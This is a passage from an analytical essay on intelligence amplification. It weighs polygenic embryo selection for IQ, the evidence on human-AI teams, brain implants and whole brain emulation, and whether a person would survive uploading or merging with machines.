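Of the three routes, only biology changes the thinker, and most recent work on it concerns embryos. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often gives a couple several embryos to choose from. A company reads the DNA in a few cells from each and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can then ask the clinic to implant the embryo with the best score.

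Carl Shulman, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out with Bostrom what this could do for intelligence. They expected significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), which announced their results. The calculation behind this is short:

expected gain = *i* × *r* × *s*

Here *s* is the spread of genetic potential among one couple's embryos, which Shulman and Bostrom cautiously estimate at a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The number *i* is how many standard deviations the best embryo lies above the average one, about 1.54 for ten embryos, and *r* is the correlation between the predicted and the true genetic value.

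With perfect prediction, *r* is 1 and the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. This matches the table in their paper. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that the table came from a simulation of ten million couples, and compares the gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. If *r* is 0.5, the gain halves to about 5.8 points.

Geneticists usually quote the share of the variation in IQ that a predictor accounts for in the population. This is easy to convert to and from *r*, because siblings have half the genetic variation of the population. A spread of 7.5 points means that genes account for half of the variation in IQ, so a predictor with an *r* of 0.5 captures 12.5% of it. The table gives the expected gain in IQ points over an embryo chosen at random.

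| Share of IQ variation captured | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (perfect, on these assumptions) | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 33% | 3.4 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 14% | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 4.9% | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds less than the first ten did.

Most of the disagreement about embryo selection is about how much of the variation in intelligence genetic predictors can explain. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis based on the state of the field in 2016 and 2017, put the limit at about a third for predictors built from common variants, which implies a gain of roughly nine IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, put the limit at 14% and said the best score then available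 explained 4.9%. He used comparisons between siblings, which is the right test because parents choose among sibling embryos. His limit implies a gain of at most six points from ten embryos, less than the eight points by which one person's results typically differ between two tests a month apart.

Comparing siblings matters because a score can reflect influences other than the child's own genes. Well-off families may share certain variants for historical reasons, while their children do well because of the family's money. According to Emily Merchant of UC Davis, the latest score for years of education accounts for about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour.

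### What the companies offer

Companies began selling trait-based embryo selection in 2025. Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that a start-up called Nucleus was first to offer IQ predictions for embryos, followed within weeks by Herasight, which claimed a gain of six to nine IQ points. (Alexander declares a conflict of interest in a footnote to Herasight's name.) CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus says it can also screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height and eye colour.

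Herasight's figure of six points from five embryos would require a predictor that captures about 24% of the variation, well above Gusev's ceiling. Much of the difference seems to come from how each side treats noise in intelligence tests. Volunteers in large genetic databases often took a test lasting a few minutes, and the noise in such a test makes genes look less predictive than they are. A company that corrects for this will report a larger gain than a critic who doesn't. The correction is legitimate if the aim is to estimate ability rather than a test score, but it depends on an estimate of how unreliable the test was.

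In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, parents who choose the highest would gain about half of it, or seven points, over the random embryo they would otherwise have used.

IVF itself reduces the gain. The best embryo may not survive freezing, the next may fail to implant, and many couples start with only about five. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* combined these losses with the scores available in 2016, the expected gain fell from about three points to 0.39 in one group of patients and 0.68 in another. Scores have improved since then, but these losses still occur.

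No study has yet followed the children to adulthood. The scores come from data on adults, and testing them directly on embryos would take decades. Alexander thinks it is common sense that a score that works for adult siblings will work for embryos. He also took some comfort from Alex Young, a geneticist whom both sides cite on misleading scores, having worked with Herasight and endorsed its research. Young's endorsement is reassuring about the company's competence, but he is not an independent referee because he collaborated with it.

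Several studies have separated the effect of a genetic variant in a child from the effect of the same variant in a parent who did not pass it on. Gusev points to a strange result from one of them, a correlation of about −0.59 between the two effects for cognitive ability. Taken at face value, this means that variants that raise a child's cognitive ability when the child inherits them tend to lower it when only a parent carries them. Gusev suspects that the correlation instead reflects confounding that nobody understands yet, which would make these estimates a poor basis for predictions about the next generation.

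Another worry is that variants that raise one trait may also raise the risk of something else. Critics point to a genetic correlation between intelligence and anorexia. Alexander replies that parents whose child turned out clever by chance would not be upset about a slightly higher risk of anorexia. This seems a fair reply for gains of a few points, but less convincing for very large gains, because nobody has experience of those.

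Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional bodies have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. Many of the objections are ethical. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that the companies pressure parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Vinge had the same fear in 1993, when he wrote that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

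Alexander answers that rich parents already buy tutors and better food, and that prices fall. Reading a genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and costs around $100 now. But IVF costs about $15,000 in the United States, much as it did 25 years ago, and it requires weeks of hormones and two minor operations. The scores also work best for people of European descent. By Herasight's own figures, choosing among five embryos cuts the risk of diabetes by 47% for a European family and 29% for an African one. Merchant worries less about a genetic divide than about what happens to social institutions when people start to believe in one.

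The main problem with embryo selection as a route to the singularity is that its effects are small and slow. The couple might have had any of the ten embryos as a child anyway, so selection makes a favorable combination of genes more likely but doesn't produce a new kind of mind. If every child gained six IQ points, about five times as many would score above 160. But IVF accounts for only 2–3% of American births, and if only those children gained the six points, the number above 160 would rise by about a tenth.

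A child selected today also won't be doing research before about 2050. Machines in the AI scenario took 49 generations to achieve a hundredfold gain, and 49 human generations of 25 years each would take more than 1,200 years.

### Stronger biological methods

Writers who want biology to produce a singularity, or at least a great many geniuses, therefore look for ways around the small number of embryos and the long wait. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen surveyed the candidates in October 2024 in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He summarised them in a table of numbers that he admitted he had made up, and appealed for money and young scientists. Both the invented numbers and the appeal suggest that the field is at an early stage.

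Turning ordinary cells into eggs could let parents choose among hundreds of embryos. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay from February 2025, puts the gain at about 6 IQ points for ten embryos, 10.5 for a hundred and 11.5 for two hundred, close to the 14% row in the table. Branwen thinks one to two standard deviations, or 15 to 30 points, might be possible in practice. Eventually, testing another embryo costs more than the gain it is likely to add is worth.

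Iterated embryo selection would avoid that limit. Laboratory staff would select the best embryos from a group, turn stem cells from them into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. A dozen rounds would then take up to six years, and the resulting child would still have to grow up. MIRI suggested that this might be the only IA technology, besides whole brain emulation, with large enough effects to change humanity's prospects with AI substantially, but it wasn't sure whether the change would be for the better.

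Nobody can do this with human cells yet. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts it more than ten years away, with a guessed cost of $1 million to $100 million, and notes that fully controlling the steps between stem cells and embryos needs fundamental breakthroughs. The process also needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people raising them, which parents may not want.

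It is also unclear whether polygenic scores remain accurate many standard deviations above the average. They describe differences among existing people, and the small effects of individual variants may stop adding up predictably long before they produce someone beyond the human range. Gene editing could in principle go just as far, but each edit adds little and may damage the cell, and a polygenic score often identifies a variant that is only near the one that has the effect. Finally, all of these methods work on embryos, so they cannot enhance people who are already alive, including those who would have to develop the methods.

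### Human and computer at the chessboard

Tools work much faster than biology, and they help adults. It is unclear how much of the resulting ability belongs to the person. Chess has the longest record, because players adopted the human-computer teams that Vinge had proposed.

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player could consult a computer during the games, and the match ended 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0. The computers made both players stronger but helped Topalov more, because he no longer lost by miscalculating.

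The most famous result came in 2005, when an online chess server held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and programs. Grandmasters entered with good computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary ones. Kasparov attributed their victory to their skill in querying the programs and comparing the results. He wrote in 2010 that a weak player with a machine and a good process had beaten a strong player with a machine and a worse process. For years, people who expected IA to do better than AI cited this tournament, which was excellent evidence at the time.

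In 2005 a good human player could still improve a chess engine's play by noticing when it misjudged a long-term plan. Later engines made fewer such mistakes, and a person who overruled one was more and more likely to be wrong. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, beat one of the best conventional engines in a hundred-game match without losing a game.

Human-computer chess survives in correspondence play, where players have days for each move and the international federation permits engines. At the highest level, almost every game is now a draw. The humans contribute either nothing or too little to affect the results. The draws don't settle which, because chess is probably a draw when both sides play well enough, and if so, a slightly better team's advantage would not show in the results.

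### Experiments on human-AI teams

Chess is a closed game with a clear winner, so it might be a bad guide to other work. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a broader test, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They extracted 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, dating from 2020 to mid-2023, that had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

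| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where humans alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat humans | −0.54 |
| The same, for making decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |

The first two rows compare people using AI with different baselines. They did considerably better than people without AI, so the tools did amplify them. But on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The positive result for creating content is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the effects came from such tasks.

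Two of the experiments show how this happens. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. The people sorting birds were good enough to know when to ignore the AI, while the people judging reviews overruled it even though they were not much better than chance.

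In principle, a team can always match its better member by adopting that member's answer, so the losses come from people misjudging when to trust the AI. Training and better interfaces might correct this, but if people just learn to always follow the AI, the team will only match the AI alone and the person will contribute nothing. The experiments predate most of today's models. As models improve, the AI alone will outperform the person on more tasks, and teams did worst on tasks of that kind.

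A medical trial from the same year found a similar pattern with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 50 doctors. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only the usual reference works, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors mostly didn't benefit from its ability. However, they had no training in using it, and the written cases already contained facts that a doctor would normally have to get from a patient.

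Work can also be organised so that people and machines aren't constantly checking each other's work. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, an AI system sorted the X-ray images by risk, sent most of them to one radiologist instead of the usual two, and marked suspicious areas. The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and did 44% fewer readings. This is a success for amplification, but the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so we can't tell how much the radiologists added.

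In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people forecast events with the help of a language model. Accuracy improved by roughly a quarter compared with people who had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. One version of the assistant followed the methods of expert forecasters, while the researchers instructed another to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. Even the overconfident version improved people's forecasts. Perhaps people are good at filtering out poor advice, or perhaps their own forecasts were weak enough that almost any capable model would have improved them.

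### Who sets the aims

If people add less and less to each task, the IA scenario becomes unstable. Competition will favour teams that leave more to the machine, and a team can save a salary by removing a human member who no longer improves the result. Engineers automate whatever they can, and people do the rest until that can be automated too. Licklider refused to call this arrangement a partnership. Amplification would then have been a stage on the way to the AI scenario, as he expected.

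Defenders of IA can answer that these experiments leave out the most important human contribution, which is choosing the goal. In each experiment, researchers chose the task and decided what counted as a good answer before the person and the machine competed. Accuracy scores don't measure whether people are still needed to decide that breast cancer is worth finding. At the AI companies, too, humans still choose the research goals, even where models are beginning to pick better next steps within a project.

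This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the experiments show that people are dispensable, but it does less to support the IA scenario. That scenario requires people to do some of the superhuman thinking as well as set the aims. Someone who only sets aims for a superhuman machine is much like a patient who decides to have an operation, which does not improve the patient's own surgical ability.

People who set a machine's aims also have to check whether it has met them. When checking is easy, as with checkmate in chess, they can direct work far beyond their own ability. Checking a diagnosis or an economic policy is much harder, because a wrong answer can look convincing for years. In such cases, people who can't follow the machine's reasoning may keep the right to decide but lose the ability to tell whether they are getting what they asked for.

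## The HTM scenario: people and machines joined

In the HTM scenario, the machine does some of a person's thinking, whereas a tool only gives the person better material to think about. One way to tell the difference is to imagine removing the machine. An engineer who loses her software works more slowly but is the same engineer. If a device in your head had recalled your memories and weighed your decisions for ten years, removing it would leave you with a different or damaged mind. The device would also think poorly on its own, because it would lack what your neurons had contributed.

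Feeling merged with a device is not enough for the kind of merger in the HTM scenario. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, and she came to feel that she and the device were one. When the manufacturer ran out of money, surgeons removed the implant against her wishes, and she mourned it as a lost part of herself. But the implant had only forecast seizures and had done none of her remembering or reasoning.

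Nor is it enough for the device to be inside the brain. Vance, in *The Merge*, profiles Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded to develop brain-computer interfaces. Vance presents him as the start of what Silicon Valley calls "the Merge", with AI fused into his brain. But the implant reads signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns them into movements of a cursor. It is a remarkable substitute for a hand, and hands don't do anyone's thinking. (Philosophers who accept the extended mind thesis, on which even a notebook can be part of a mind, would draw the line elsewhere.)

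A real merger could happen gradually, with implants taking on more of a living brain's work. Or a whole brain emulation could replace the brain, leaving a mind that is organised like a human one but runs entirely on a computer. Chalmers counted emulations as AI, but they belong in this scenario to the extent that they carry on the minds of particular people.

### Kurzweil's extra neocortex

Ray Kurzweil's is the best-known version of gradual merger. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), it has five steps:

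1. Computers match the raw power of a human brain, which Kurzweil puts at 10^16 calculations per second.
2. Better scanners, eventually including robots the size of blood cells, show how the brain works, and engineers copy its methods.
3. By 2029 a machine passes the Turing test, so that a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation.
4. Tiny robots in the brain ("nanobots") connect living neurons to computers, and human thinking becomes partly non-biological.
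5. The non-biological part keeps improving exponentially while the biological part stays the same. By 2045 the machine part does nearly all the thinking.

Kurzweil calls the last step the Singularity. He expected the non-biological intelligence created in the year it occurs to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He based this forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each advance in technology makes the next one easier to design.

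The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates and describes the connection in more detail. Kurzweil thinks of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a hierarchy whose lowest levels recognise simple things such as edges and whose highest levels recognise abstract ones such as irony. Our ancestors became cleverer as their neocortex grew. In the 2030s, he predicts, nanobots will connect its top levels to further levels made of simulated neurons in distant data centres.

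You would have more abstract thoughts with this extra neocortex, and you would use it as you use the one you have, without looking anything up. Kurzweil expects this to have expanded human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. The design clearly passes the removal test, since losing the signal would be something like having a stroke.

Nobody has built such a nanobot. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that connecting the brain to the cloud depends on breakthroughs in neuroscience that are still purely speculative. The neuroscientist David Linden thought the gaps between brain cells were too small for robots to move through. A robot that stayed in a blood vessel would avoid this problem, but it would have to sense and stimulate neurons through the vessel's wall.

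The company Synchron already places electrodes in a blood vessel in the brain. According to Paradromics' *Think Fast*, such systems are orders of magnitude slower than Paradromics' own implant, which goes into the brain tissue. Paradromics competes with Synchron, but one would expect electrodes outside the tissue to pick up a weaker signal.

### Replacing the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec imagined an operation that replaces a patient's brain with a computer program, layer by layer. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top few millimetres of brain and writes a program that imitates them. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program and check that they feel the same. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes the tissue, leaves the program running in its place and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull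 is empty, and the surgeon connects the program to a new body.

Robin Hanson was more interested in the economic effects. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he supposes that engineers learn to emulate particular brains before anyone understands how minds work. The emulations, or "ems", could do any desk job the original people could do. Employers would therefore copy the best workers, and Hanson guesses that most ems would descend from a few hundred people. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human. Copies would be so cheap that wages would fall close to the cost of the hardware. People who remained biological would need investments to live on.

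Hanson's economy doubles every month or so, and the whole era might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as a thousand years or more. Ems change the world by running faster than the people they came from. They don't need to be cleverer, so nobody has to design a better mind. Vinge calls this weak superhumanity.

The scenario requires ems to arrive before other machines can do the same work more cheaply. That assumption was reasonable in 2016 but is less plausible now, because AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development while brain emulation is still limited to insects.

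### What implants can do

In 1993 Vinge estimated how fast a link between brain and computer would have to be, in bits per second (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice). A link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might provide about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to understand the fine structure of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely.

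Progress since then has been impressive for patients but slow by Vinge's measure. In a 2017 Stanford study, three people controlled a cursor at 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual rate for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and reports that several Neuralink patients had exceeded it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* that one of them had reached 11.32 bits per second by October 2026.

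The usual formula for such a score is:

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (right choices − wrong choices) / seconds

Here *N* is the number of targets on the screen. With a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts for about 9.8 bits, so a score of 11.32 means slightly more than one correct click per second. The score depends on the task, which is one reason to be careful when comparing results from different laboratories.

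Other implants decode attempted speech. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, compares Neuralink's first speech result, from October 2026, with those of three universities. The University of California, Davis, arguably has the most impressive of these results, although not the fastest. A man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, used its implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, or six to seven hours a day. He produced over 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he can work full time and doesn't need researchers present.

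| Implant | People | Electrodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, cursor, 2017 | 3 | 96 or 192 | 1.4–3.7 bits per second |
| Stanford, speech, 2023 | 1 | 256 | 62 words a minute, 23.8% wrong |
| UC San Francisco, speech, 2023 | 1 | 253 | 78 words a minute |
| UC Davis, speech, 2026 | 1 | 256 | 99% accuracy, 3,800 hours at home |
| Neuralink, cursor, 2026 | 1 | over 1,000 | 11.32 bits per second |
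| Neuralink, speech, 2026 | 1 | over 1,000 | 75 words a minute, 5.8% wrong |

Words per minute are hard to convert into bits. Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, shows that the usual accuracy scores can overstate a system's performance, because they cover only the words it supports, not everything the user might want to say. As a rough guide, English text carries about one bit per letter, since most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. A rate of 75 words per minute, at five letters per word, is about 6 bits per second.

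The best results for patients are between 6 and 11 bits per second, roughly a tenth of Vinge's lower figure. He seems to have overestimated how much a patient needs, because that rate has been enough for a full-time job. His higher figure is still about 90,000 times the record.

Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its implant on a benchmark the company designed. This is the device's capacity, and no patient has communicated at near that speed. If the figure is right, electrodes may soon no longer be the limiting factor.

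Few people are involved so far. Neuralink had implanted its device in 21 people by January 2026 and in more than 30 by November, when American regulators let it begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can lead to approval. Success in the trial would not automatically allow the company to sell the implant (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). In China, three patients of the company StairMed control cursors with a delay of less than a twentieth of a second (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work*).

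Implants also have to last. Neuralink's has more than 1,000 electrodes on threads thinner than a hair, according to Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants*. But only 10–15% of the electrodes were working in Arbaugh's brain when Musk discussed the results in 2024, and 39% in the second patient's. An older design has done better. Hahn (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, found that most such implants in 14 people could still decode intended movements, in one case after 7.3 years. Brain signals also drift, so the software needs regular retraining. Neuralink trained a model on 50,000 hours of recordings, which cut retraining for some users from ten minutes a day to about ten minutes a week.

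Every thread displaces some brain tissue, so nobody can simply add millions of them. Living cells might serve as the wires instead. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which surgeons lay laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the brain. The neurons grow into the brain, a camera or electrodes read their activity, and light sends signals back. However, a patent does not show that the design works.

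Healthy people might prefer an interface that requires no surgery. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers as they typed. Their model got 29% of characters wrong when it used the brain's magnetic fields, which require a large and expensive scanner to measure, and 65% wrong when it used electrodes on the scalp. Typing conveyed the sentences more accurately than either method.

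Almost all of these devices only read from the brain. A merged mind would also need to receive information from the machine, and less has been achieved in that direction. PRIMA, a retinal implant with 378 light-sensitive pixels, let many people with a common form of blindness read letters again in a trial published in 2025. The optic nerve, by comparison, has about a million fibres. PRIMA also had the advantage of replacing a channel that the brain could already use. Vinge thought that adding a new high-bandwidth channel would be vastly harder, and that "just sticking a grid" of receivers into a brain wouldn't work. He suggested that the grid might have to be present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

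The human brain gives some idea of how close a connection a merger might need. Its two halves, which normally make up one mind, communicate through about 200 million fibres. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. If an implant now records 1,000 neurons, reaching the 16 billion or so in the neocortex would take 24 doublings, or nearly 170 years at that rate. Kurzweil's nanobots may not need to reach every neuron, but even one in a thousand would take about a century. Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 on the growth of computing, which has been faster than the growth in neural connections. To reach every neuron by then, the number recorded would have to double every nine or ten months.

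### Ten bits a second

A faster connection to a computer is useful only if the person can keep up. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. Their simplest example is an expert typist, who presses ten keys a second at about one bit each. They found similar rates in video games, memory contests and solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded. They predicted that Musk would communicate with a computer through his implant at about the same rate, and said he could use a telephone instead.

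The Peking University psychologist Fang Fang gives a similar range. 方 (2026), in *开辟脑机接口“通信带宽”增强新范式*, puts conscious thought and language at 10 to 50 bits per second, while the senses send the brain about 11 million. (Zheng and Meister's figure for the senses is closer to a billion, so nobody should lean on the exact ratio.)

If these estimates are right, a faster link would not speed up anyone's conscious thinking. The cursor records fit this fairly well. They rose from under 4 bits per second to about 11, a rate that people with working hands had already reached. If the limit is in the mind rather than the hand, the records should soon level off.

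The limit may not be completely fixed. Fang's team studied the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of around ten cycles per second, and found that people with a faster rhythm could follow faster speech. When the researchers sped up the rhythm with electrical stimulation, people understood more of a recording that had been too fast for them. The gain is real, but nothing in these results suggests that people could take in information a thousand times faster.

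A better reply is that 10 bits per second counts only deliberate choices. Discussing the same research, Paradromics puts the rate for coordinating the body's joints at 465 bits per second, nearly all of it unconscious. Zheng and Meister themselves distinguish an "outer brain", which handles large amounts of sensory and movement information, from an "inner brain", which reduces it to the few bits that matter. A machine could work as part of the outer brain, and its conclusions would reach the person as hunches, like those of the creature with extraordinarily good intuition that Vinge described in 1998.

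This gets around the limit, but the conscious person would still check and choose at about 10 bits per second, however much thinking went on outside consciousness. The more the machine part contributed, the smaller the share of the thinking the person could supervise.

### Mapping a brain

Emulation needs a very detailed map of the brain rather than a fast link to it. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the job into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a working model and running the model on a large enough computer. Scanning in this detail currently means cutting a dead brain into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice, so the procedure Moravec imagined, with the patient awake, is a long way off.

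| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All of it (1986) |
| Fruit fly larva | about 3,000 | Whole brain (2023) |
| Adult fruit fly | about 139,000 | Whole brain (2024) |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre (2025) |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre (2024) |

Going from mapping the worm's brain to mapping the adult fly's, which is about 460 times larger, took 38 years. A mouse's brain is about 500 times larger than the fly's, and a human's is about 1,200 times larger than the mouse's. AI has made the tracing much faster, so the next steps need not take as long. But the images of that one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of storage, and at that rate a whole human brain would need more than a million times as much.

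Scientists have had a complete wiring map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still can't use it to reproduce all of the worm's behaviour. In 2023 a team at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. The results often differed from what researchers would expect from the map, partly because neurons also influence each other through chemicals that don't travel along the mapped connections.

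Results from the fly have been more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's map into a computer model that treated every neuron as the same simple unit. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which neurons make the fly extend its mouthparts. That is a good result for such a crude model, but it covers a reflex. An emulation of a person would also have to reproduce that person's memories and habits.

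Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain vary widely because nobody knows how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom's range runs from about 10^18 operations per second, if simulating the firing of neurons is enough, to 10^25 if the model must include their chemistry. Kurzweil's estimate for uploading a particular person was 10^19. The fastest scientific supercomputer of 2025 reached nearly 2 × 10^18, so by the lowest of these estimates a powerful enough computer already exists, but the map and model of the brain are still missing.

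### Tallinn's train

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, doubted that people would have time to merge with machines. Wood recounts in *Future Technology* that Tallinn compared superhuman AI to an intercity train coming at full speed, and trying to merge with it to standing in front of the train with your thumb out, hoping for a lift. Wood explains that the merger scenario assumes a "soft take-off", in which AI improves slowly enough for humans to stay in charge.

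Tallinn had three reasons for thinking that a sudden take-off was possible. A take-off requires only that computers become better than humans at writing software, not that exponential progress go on for ever. The right algorithm might appear without warning, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did in 1993. And because hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the algorithm, the first superhuman AI might run on a computer far faster than it needs.

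Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, which supports the argument about software. The argument about spare hardware has held up poorly, because companies trained today's leading models on the largest computers they could build, and the public watched the models improve over several years.

But merger could come too late even if AI advances slowly. The record for controlling a cursor with a brain implant roughly tripled between 2017 and 2026, doubling every five or six years. The length of task that AI can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. These are different kinds of quantity, but it is hard to think of a comparison in which implants are improving faster. Implants also require surgery and years of trials, and the current trials are for people with serious illnesses or injuries.

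Kurzweil's own dates allow for a long wait. If machines reach the human level in 2029 and the Singularity comes in 2045, there are sixteen years in which machines are at least our equals and the merger is incomplete. Kurzweil isn't worried, because he expects these machines to be part of our society and to reflect our values. That may be so, but it is a hope about how AI will behave, and it doesn't give people any more time. (AI might also speed up the work on merger itself, which would change the order of events.)

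Even if the connection arrives in time, the human part may slow the rest down. If the machine part thinks a million times faster than a person, it could do eleven and a half days' worth of human thinking in the second it spends waiting for an answer from the neurons. It could consult them often and lose most of its speed, or consult them rarely and do nearly all the thinking itself, a tradeoff that a rival with no human part wouldn't face.

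Defenders of merger can reply that the biological part doesn't always need to keep pace with the machine part. Someone's basic values don't change from one second to the next, so the machine part could consult them rarely and still act on them. But the person would then mainly supply values while the machine did most of the thinking, which is close to the AI scenario. Emulation handles the problem better, because all of an em's mind runs at the same speed. Kurzweil's answer leads to much the same result, since he accepts that the biological part will become insignificant. Both answers keep up with the machines by replacing the biological brain or making it insignificant, which raises the question of whether the person would survive.

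### Would it still be you?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that you might not survive an upload or a radical merger, even if the result thought it was you. She argues mainly against patternism, the view that you are the pattern of information processing in your brain and that you survive as long as the pattern does. Moravec held this view and called the rest "mere jelly". Sarosiek notes that Kurzweil compares a mind to a picture file, which looks the same whether stored on a floppy disk or a USB stick.

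Schneider asks what happens if a machine scans your brain without harming it and runs the pattern on a computer. Two beings then have the pattern, and one could go on holiday while the other goes to work, so they can't both be you. The one in your old body has the better claim, so having the pattern can't be enough to make someone you. A patternist could add that you must also follow a continuous path through space and time. This excludes the copy, but it also rules out ordinary uploading, because the pattern moves from a brain to a computer without following such a path. The comparison with a picture file doesn't help, because copying a file also leaves you with two.

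She has another argument, which doesn't depend on copies. Merging is meant to change your pattern, and Kurzweil wants to change it a millionfold. If you are your pattern, it's unclear why you would survive that. Patternists need a principled way to distinguish changes you would presumably survive, such as learning French, from those you presumably wouldn't, such as having every memory replaced. Schneider doesn't think they have one. This argument seems to me the harder one to answer, because it uses the patternists' own standard and applies to gradual merger as much as to uploading.

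The usual argument that a person could survive merging with a machine relies on gradual replacement. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of a man's brain every month with circuits that work in exactly the same way. After any one month he is surely the same person, so after a hundred months he should be too. But small changes can add up. Someone who lost 1% of his memories every month would end up with none, though no single month would seem fatal. Chalmers's case is stronger because only the brain's material changes, while the mind works as it did before. For the same reason, it supports replacing a brain much more than enlarging one.

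Kurzweil himself raised a puzzle about gradual replacement in 2005. If circuits replace a person's neurons one by one, the person seems to survive, while a scan made all at once seems to produce only a copy, even though both procedures can end with identical machines. Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is the kind most likely to preserve the person, and he gives arguments for and against the other kinds doing so.

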